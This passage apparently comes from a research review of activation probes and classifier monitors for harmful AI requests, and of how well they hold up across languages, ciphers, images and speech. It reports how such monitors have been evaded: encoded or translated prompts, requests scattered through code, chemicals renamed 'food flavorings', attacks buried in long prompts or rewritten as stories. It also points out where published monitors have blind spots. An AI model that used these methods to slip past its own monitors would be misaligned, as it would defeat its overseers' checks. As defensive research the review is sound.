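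Llama-3.3-70B probably understood little of the encoded text. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on nine ciphers, showing them three examples of a text with its enciphered version and asking them to decipher a new one. Answers had to match the original exactly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 45.14%, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.42%. A model could grasp the topic of a message without reproducing every letter, and the ciphers were not the same as OMNIGuard's. Still, a model that can hardly decipher anything is unlikely to provide reliable information about the content of an enciphered request.

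Verma and colleagues also measured how well Llama-3.3-70B could tell positive from negative film reviews in each language and encoding. OMNIGuard was generally more accurate where the model did better on the reviews, as expected if the monitor depends on the model's understanding. But OMNIGuard was sometimes fairly accurate even where the model was close to guessing. Perhaps the activations held information about harm that the model could not use for the reviews. The same pattern would also appear if OMNIGuard tended to flag unfamiliar text, because doing so raises accuracy on mostly harmful prompts but not on an evenly split set of reviews.

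Another test used requests written as computer code. A version of OMNIGuard trained only on English prompts was about 50% accurate, but fewer than five examples brought it close to 100%. This resembles the threshold problem in low-resource languages, where a handful of examples also helped. But the harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless texts from a collection of online comments, so the examples may have taught the classifier to distinguish the two sources.

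### Images and speech

For images and speech, Verma and colleagues used different models and trained a new classifier for each. They chose layer 22 of 28 in Molmo-7B by comparing images with their captions, and layer 21 of 32 in LLaMA-Omni 8B by comparing recordings with transcripts. The results therefore show that harm can be detected within each medium, but not that a detector trained on text will work on images or speech. SONAR's speech encoders, which were trained to give a spoken sentence the same numbers as its written form, are closer to what such a detector would need.

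OMNIGuard caught 95.4% of harmful picture-question pairs, compared with 88.7% for VLMGuard, a detector trained on the same data. In three collections where the question looks harmless without the picture, OMNIGuard caught between 89% and 99.8%. These collections contain only harmful cases, so the results don't measure false alarms. The training data had 3,024 harmful pairs but only 517 harmless ones, all from a single collection, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise that collection.

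Accuracy on speech averaged 93.1%, but it was 82.0% on one of the mixed collections, where the text detector reached 93.2% on the same material in written English. Much of the test speech came from the same synthesiser as the training speech, so the results may not hold for strong accents or noisy rooms.

OMNIGuard caught at least 98.8% of harmful requests in each of four collections that present them as text inside a picture. Its one complete failure was on a fifth collection, where the text in the picture is also encoded and it caught only 0.4%. Molmo-7B, a small model, probably could not decode the text, so its activations contained nothing for the classifier to detect. A monitor cannot be relied on to flag a prompt just because the model fails to understand it.

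*OmniGuard* (2025), a different system with the same name, uses one trained guard model for text, images, video and audio. The model generates reasoning about the input before giving a verdict, which takes far more computation than running a probe.

### Features as detectors

Sparse autoencoders raised some of the hope for a detector that works across surface forms. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers used them to extract up to 34 million features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and many responded to the same thing in several languages and in images. Such a feature resembles an entry in an ontology, except that it is learned in training rather than written by a linguist. But the resemblance can mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post from the time, points out that the feature named after the Golden Gate Bridge fits its name only when it is very active.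 The post estimates from a graph that this is less than 10% of the time the feature is active.

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested whether features make better detectors than raw activations. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons, then tested them on a version of the prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and converted into encodings. The classifier trained on features had an AUROC of 0.96, and the one trained on raw activations 0.90. The gap was smaller on the original prompts. In one example, filling a harmless question about pneumonia with misspellings changed the label from the classifier trained on raw activations, but not from the one trained on features.

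Bricken and colleagues presented this as preliminary work, and the advantage depended on several choices, including training the autoencoder on extra biology text and using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. On prompts written by people, using only the last token worked better, and in Claude 3 Sonnet raw activations did slightly better than features. The test set also mixed translations with encodings, so the 0.96 does not measure how well the classifier handled encodings alone.

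Features were also useful because a person can look up what each one responds to. One feature that counted strongly towards a harmless verdict responded to document formatting instructions, which have nothing to do with biology. The classifier on raw activations depended on the same cue, but nobody could have seen this from its weights.

Later comparisons over many datasets were less favourable to features. On average, probes on features did worse than ordinary logistic regression on raw activations. Researchers still use features, partly because, according to *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), they can expose a misleading correlation before it causes errors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists features among several ways to improve on a simple linear probe, along with attention and moving averages over tokens.

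### How well models handle encoded text

Models have improved greatly since the *CipherBank* tests, at least on common encodings. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), three current models from different companies each recovered at least 86 of 87 messages in one standard encoding and at least 53 of 56 in another. Unfamiliar ciphers are harder. *Rashid* (2026) replaced the letters of texts in five languages using a key unknown to the models, and the models it tested did not come close to recovering the originals, even when explicitly told to try. The study leaves open whether training or more text would change this.

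A model can also pick up part of a code from the prompt. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, replaced many words in a set of examples with unrelated words. In one version, each word always had the same replacement, so a reader could work out the code. In the other, the replacement changed at random every time. Given 20 example product reviews, Llama-3.1-8B judged whether a new review was positive with 72.3% accuracy in the first version and 64.7% in the second. The gain from consistent replacement was usually small but appeared in most tests, and it was no larger in a model with 70 billion parameters.

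The researchers then used the logit lens to see which word the model predicted at each point. As a replaced word recurred, the deeper layers began to rank its replacement above the original. A model that has to infer a code therefore represents more of it towards the end of a prompt, and a probe that averages over all tokens mixes these later activations with earlier ones that contain less of the code. The study did not test probes or harmful requests, so this only suggests that probes would work better at later positions.

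The best layer to examine depends on whether one wants to detect a concept or recover the words. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning with every letter shifted by 13 places. They asked it, for example, to name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. To detect a concept such as Sally Ride, they subtracted the model's activations for random words from its activations for her name in plain English. The resulting direction matched the model's activations best where the encoded reasoning mentioned her. This method worked best around layer 20 of 80, whereas the logit lens recovered the English words best around layer 58.

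That is a clear case of a concept detector built on plain text working on encoded text. However, the model was writing the code, so it may have represented Sally Ride before encoding her name. A model that receives encoded text has to go from the code to the concept. Fang and Marks add that their light training may have left the model's original representations mostly intact, and that a code that a model developed itself might not correspond so neatly to English.

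If a model decodes a message only while writing its reasoning, a probe on the last token of the prompt will run too early. Applying the probe to the reasoning as well might solve that problem, but the alarm would come later.

### Does a monitor depend on the model's understanding?

These results suggest that a monitor on activations can detect only what the model has understood. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that OMNIGuard might miss harm in any language, image or sound the model does not understand.

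The claim is slightly too strong, because activations also hold information about the characters themselves. A probe trained on an encoding can learn to flag the encoded string for an alarming word, even if the model never connects that string with the plain word. OMNIGuard could have done this for the eight encodings in its training data. The claim is much more plausible for a probe trained only on plain text, which has had no chance to learn such strings. If that probe works on encoded text, the model has probably decoded the text, unless some cue such as length has survived the encoding.

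The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that changed the model's understanding but not the probe. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain text and applied them to versions of Llama 3.1 that had each learned to decode one of five ciphers. The probes detected harmful content in the enciphered text without retraining. Yang and colleagues found a link between general ability and harm detection in Swahili, which is consistent with this result. Their curve fitted the results closely (*R*² = 0.988), though it had three adjustable constants and covered a single family of models.

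Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, show how easily researchers can mistake a cue that survives encoding, such as prompt length, for understanding. They trained probes on plain prompts inside two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and applied them to 19 encodings. The harmful and harmless prompts covered the same topics but differed in length, and that difference survived every encoding. By an ordinary significance test, the probes detected harm in 17 encodings in one guard and 12 in the other. After a correction for length, those counts fell to six and seven.

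Zhang and colleagues then counted an encoding only if the probes did clearly better on it than on encodings that the underlying model could not decode at all. Four encodings passed in each guard, all of them light alterations of the text rather than real ciphers. The most striking result of the first analysis, that one guard seemed to represent the content of a cipher but never blocked it, was an artefact. Zhang and colleagues class the real ciphers as unmeasured, because a linear probe can miss content that a guard does represent. OMNIGuard's results on encodings had no comparable controls.

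A guard can also represent the harm in a prompt and still give the wrong verdict. After a further check with prompts that the probes had not seen in any form, Zhang and colleagues found one alteration for which both guards seemed to represent the harm but let the prompt through, in 8 of 100 cases for one guard and 7 of 100 for the other. Aziz and colleagues found the same gap in low-resource languages. The probes that Schwarz tested made many mistakes even in plain English.

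An operator can avoid part of the dependence by detecting the encoding instead of the harm. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a probe that detects whether a model is encoding its own output. It raised no false alarms on 1,489 ordinary responses, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.25%. The rate could be higher on material that merely resembles encoded text, and a probe of this kind might respond to any difficult task. A similar detector for prompts could flag encoded text that the model might not understand, without having to decode it. The operator could then send that text to a decoding program or a stronger model, as a safety net like Vauquois's.

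## Released models and monitors in use

Most people who use AI use commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, whose activations only the companies can read. Outside researchers can send these models the same request in several languages and judge the replies, but they depend on what the companies publish to learn about the models' monitors.

### Separating the sources of unsafe replies

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared models' replies to the 315 harmful requests in MultiJail, each in English and nine other languages. They sent every version ten times to 61 model configurations, which produced about 1.9 million replies. The configurations came from 16 models in five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek), run at up to four levels of output randomness. GPT-5.2 judged the replies. In a sample of 300, its verdicts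 matched those of two human evaluators 93% to 97% of the time.

The share of unsafe replies ran from 2.3% for the safest Claude configuration to 28.1% for the least safe Grok one. A percentage like this mixes several things together. The model may be careless in general, the request may be hard to handle safely, or the language may cause trouble. Zhang and colleagues separated these with item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Here the models are the students and a safe reply is a correct answer:

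*P*(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ is the model's general safety, measured in English.
- δ is how much safer or less safe the model is in this language than in English.
- β is the difficulty of the request in English.
- γ is the difficulty the language adds to every request, for every model.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this language.
- α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

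Suppose a model has a θ of 2, a request has a β of 0.5, and α is 1. In English the other terms are zero, so the chance of a safe reply is σ(1.5), or 82%. In Swahili the model might be slightly weaker (δ = −0.3) and the language slightly harder (γ = 0.2), which lowers the chance to σ(1), or 73%. If this request is also unusually difficult in Swahili (τ = 1), the chance falls to σ(0), or 50%.

Zhang and colleagues could estimate the terms separately because every model received every request in every language. If all the models do worse on all the Swahili requests, γ accounts for the drop. If only one model does worse on them, δ accounts for it. If all the models do badly on one request in Swahili but well on the same request in English, τ accounts for it. The data alone do not determine a unique split, since a lower γ and a higher τ for every request would fit equally well. The researchers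 therefore assumed that most values of τ are close to zero, and kept τ especially close to zero for 40 requests that gave similar results across languages.

The values of τ depend on the choice of English as the reference language. With other languages as the reference, two lists of the 100 largest gaps shared about 55 entries on average. That overlap is far larger than chance would produce, but too small to treat any single gap as established.

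### Models that do worst in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe replies most often in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones, but none from GPT or Gemini. Grok's replies were unsafe 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. These results differ from the usual account, which is that safety training works best in English and weakens in other languages. Aziz and colleagues found evidence for that account in three small open models, where they measured a sharp drop in refusals outside English.

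The count of 22 exaggerates how widespread the pattern is, because a model run at four settings is counted four times. If the Grok and DeepSeek models all ran at four settings, their 20 configurations are just five models. The difference also matters less for DeepSeek, since only about 3% of its replies were unsafe overall.

Grok may have given harmless answers to the Bengali requests by accident, because it did not understand them. Zhang and colleagues classed only 2.2% of the family's replies as failures to understand. After they corrected for these, English was still 6 to 9 percentage points worse than each low-resource language. Another possibility is that requests first written in English work best in English. The researchers consider this unlikely because the pattern reappeared with XSafety, a separate set of requests, but XSafety also consists largely of translations.

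On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were again worst in English, but eight fewer of them were Grok configurations and eight were GPT configurations, up from none. A model's worst language therefore depends partly on the requests, and developers cannot assume that their model performs best in English.

When models received the same request ten times, they also gave a mix of safe and unsafe replies more often in low-resource languages than in English. This inconsistency helps users who repeat a request. If a model always fails on the same 10% of requests, repeating one doesn't change the result. A model with the same overall failure rate, but a 10% chance of failing on every attempt, will give at least one unsafe reply in ten tries about 65% of the time.

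The specific gaps were also more common in Javanese and Swahili, the two languages with the least training text. With the 40 fixed requests excluded and each language's overall effect accounted for, 44% of requests were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps often involved theft and weapons, while those involving discrimination were smaller.

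Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but bad translations caused some of the extreme values. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". A helpful answer about warming a car is harmless, so part of such a gap may be an error in the test. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found problems in 11% of the 945 translations they rated. They also looked at 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme gaps and judged that 12 involved a foreign concept or had lost their threatening tone. GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 English originals as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

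### Harms translated into Indian languages

Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, tested which kinds of harm persist when prompts are translated. They used 140 adversarial prompts, which use tactics such as role-play to get past a model's safety training, and 140 prompts about real-world harms such as misinformation. A translation model translated the prompts into five Indian languages, and students fluent in each language corrected the translations. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered the prompts, and a larger model judged whether each reply was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

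| Language | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

The figures are averages over the three models, and the last column is 100% minus the other two. Harmful replies were more than four times as common in Gujarati and Kannada as in English. LLaMA-3-8B produced over two-thirds of them, with a rate above 45% in both languages. The models refused slightly more often in Hindi than in English.

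Shukla and colleagues report that attacks succeeded much more often in translation when the prompts were adversarial, but that the effect was more moderate for prompts about real-world harms. They also note that the real-world prompts contributed little to either rate and mostly produced confused or off-topic answers. The contrast may therefore partly reflect how often the models misunderstood each kind of prompt. One model, asked in Kannada for help with a phishing email, replied with facts about the Kannada language and the silk of Karnataka.

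The paper's evidence does not support two of its stronger claims. It describes a "complete collapse" of safety in Indian languages, based on a comparison with another study's figures for French, Spanish and German. But the models in that study refused 82.7% of the English requests, more than twice the rate in this paper, so much of the contrast comes from different models and tests. The share of replies that were neither refusals nor harmful was the same in English and Gujarati by the paper's own figures, although the paper states that it was far lower in English.

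### What replies leave open

A harmless reply to a harmful request can mean that the model recognised the harm, that it misunderstood the request, or that an outside filter blocked the answer. Shukla and colleagues count these blocks as failures of the model. An unsafe reply is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to represent the harm, or represented it and failed to refuse. A probe would help only if the model represented the harm.

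Similarly, the terms in Zhang and colleagues' formula locate a failure in a model, a language or a single request, but do not explain it. The researchers also found that models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others, and concluded that models refuse mainly through a shared mechanism. But the same pattern would appear, whatever happened inside each model, if careful companies trained their models to refuse every kind of harmful request and careless companies trained theirs to refuse none. Experiments that remove a refusal direction are much better evidence for a shared mechanism.

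### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

Companies can read their own models' activations, and they seldom need to rely on a probe alone. McKenzie and colleagues tested a simple way to combine a probe with a larger monitor. They ranked conversations by the probe's score, then had a language model read and score the text of those nearest the middle of the ranking. They averaged the two scores for these conversations and kept the probe's score for the rest.

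With a specially trained Llama-3.1-8B as the larger monitor, checking 40% of conversations worked as well as checking all of them. In general, combining the probe with a language model matched a larger monitor while using a half to a third of the computation. The combination often did better than either part alone, even when the language model was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. It did not beat the best monitor tested, Llama-3.3-70B. Pangloss had also combined engines with different weaknesses, but it ran all of them on every sentence, which saved no computation.

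Choosing the middle of the ranking made sense because half of the test conversations were high-stakes. If only one prompt in a thousand is harmful, almost everything near the middle is harmless. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend this rule for real use, where an operator would set the boundaries by score instead.

They also tested whether a probe trained in one language worked in others. A probe trained on conversations in English, French, German or Hindi did about as well on the other three. The result is encouraging, particularly for Hindi, but one language model wrote all the conversations, and a classifier that only counted words reached 88.9% accuracy on them. The test is therefore closer to Balani and Panda's easy test than to their hard one. All four languages also have more training text than Amharic or Twi.

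### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The research informed the probes Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini. The paper also describes a system that relies on the probe when its score is very low or very high and sends the prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash when the score falls in between. With Flash handling about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. It could outperform Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlapped.

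To calculate these average errors, the researchers weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all real prompts are harmless.

A simple probe that averages over all tokens in a prompt missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks placed inside very long prompts full of computer code. A request of twenty tokens hardly affects an average over hundreds of thousands. The probe the researchers selected for further tests computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks, although its training prompts were all short.

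The selected probe did much worse when a language model had rewritten the attacks as natural parts of a story. It missed 42.5% of these rewritten attacks, and Flash missed 20.7%. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### Anthropic's classifiers for Claude

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report figures from a month of real traffic. Their system looks for exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version checked prompts and replies separately, and attackers got past it by scattering a request through a computer program or by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings". The new version reads the prompt and reply together, in three steps:

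1. A linear probe computes a score at every token, and a running average smooths the scores so that one odd token cannot raise an alarm.
2. If the smoothed score passes a threshold, a separate classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange.
3. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's score and blocks the exchange if the total is too high.

The probe uses activations from all layers, which avoids having to pick one. In tests on about 7,000 stored attack exchanges, it missed about 1.4% of attacks, and versions that used fewer layers did worse. The probe and a text classifier also had less overlap in their mistakes than two text classifiers did, so averaging the probe's score with the text classifier's helped.

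In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real conversations without acting on the scores. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation. The abstract of the conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a lower refusal rate, 0.036%, but that figure matches an earlier two-stage system without a probe.

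Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as a share of all traffic. The difference is tiny if harmful exchanges are rare, and the false-alarm rate is very low either way. But Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful, or estimate how many harmful ones the system missed in real traffic.

Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, meaning a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The older system had 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield an average of 3.7 such weaknesses, and one or none about 12% of the time if the discoveries were independent. The new system is probably more secure, but one discovery is too few to show how much more.

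Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% when the questions were disguised with one method, and to 49% with another. This supports the idea that hiding information from a monitor tends to make the model's answer worse. Because the drop varied so much between the two methods, attackers may well find one that harms the answers less.

Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which describe another two-stage design. A fast classifier determines whether the content is about biology, and if it is, a second check runs that uses more compute. This kind of first stage might carry over to other languages better than one that looks for harm, because Du and colleagues found that models recognise topics almost as well in other languages as in English. The drawback is that the second check also runs on many harmless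 biology questions.

### Languages in the published results

Cunningham and colleagues give no results by language. The nine test sets in Google DeepMind's main results differ in length, number of turns and type of attack, but not by language. Both systems may work well in Swahili, but these results don't show whether they do.

An average over all traffic would hide even a large problem in a language with little traffic. Suppose that one exchange in a thousand is in Swahili and that the false-alarm rate there is ten times as high as elsewhere. A system that would otherwise raise 500 false alarms per million exchanges would then raise about 505. Harmful Swahili requests that the system missed would not appear in the figures.

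A two-stage design should cope with moderate shifts in the scores. In the earlier invented example, a translated harmful prompt scored 1.8, below the threshold of 2.3. If the first-stage probe sends every prompt scoring above 1 to the larger classifier, the classifier can still correct the probe's error.

The design helps much less if the probe ranks prompts badly in that language. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for alarms, a probe that sends 5.5% of harmless prompts to the larger classifier would also send 95% of harmful ones at an AUROC of 0.99, 32% at 0.79 and 8% at 0.56. Balani and Panda found an AUROC of roughly 0.79 for Swahili with hard negatives, and 0.56 for Amharic. The larger classifier would never receive the other 92% of harmful Amharic prompts, however well it works in Amharic. As before, these figures assume that every harmless prompt is a hard negative.

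The attacks on Anthropic's system provide some indirect evidence about how well it works across languages. Attackers could earn up to $35,000, so they had a strong reason to try other languages, and if an ordinary translation had been enough to get past the system, somebody would probably have discovered this. However, Cunningham and colleagues do not report which languages were tried, and few paid attackers are likely to be fluent in a language such as Amharic.

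Companies also choose what to publish, and they have a legitimate reason to withhold detection rates by language, since attackers could use them to choose which language to write in. But a company could give the same reason for not publishing them if its monitor worked badly outside English, or if it had never measured how well the monitor worked in other languages.
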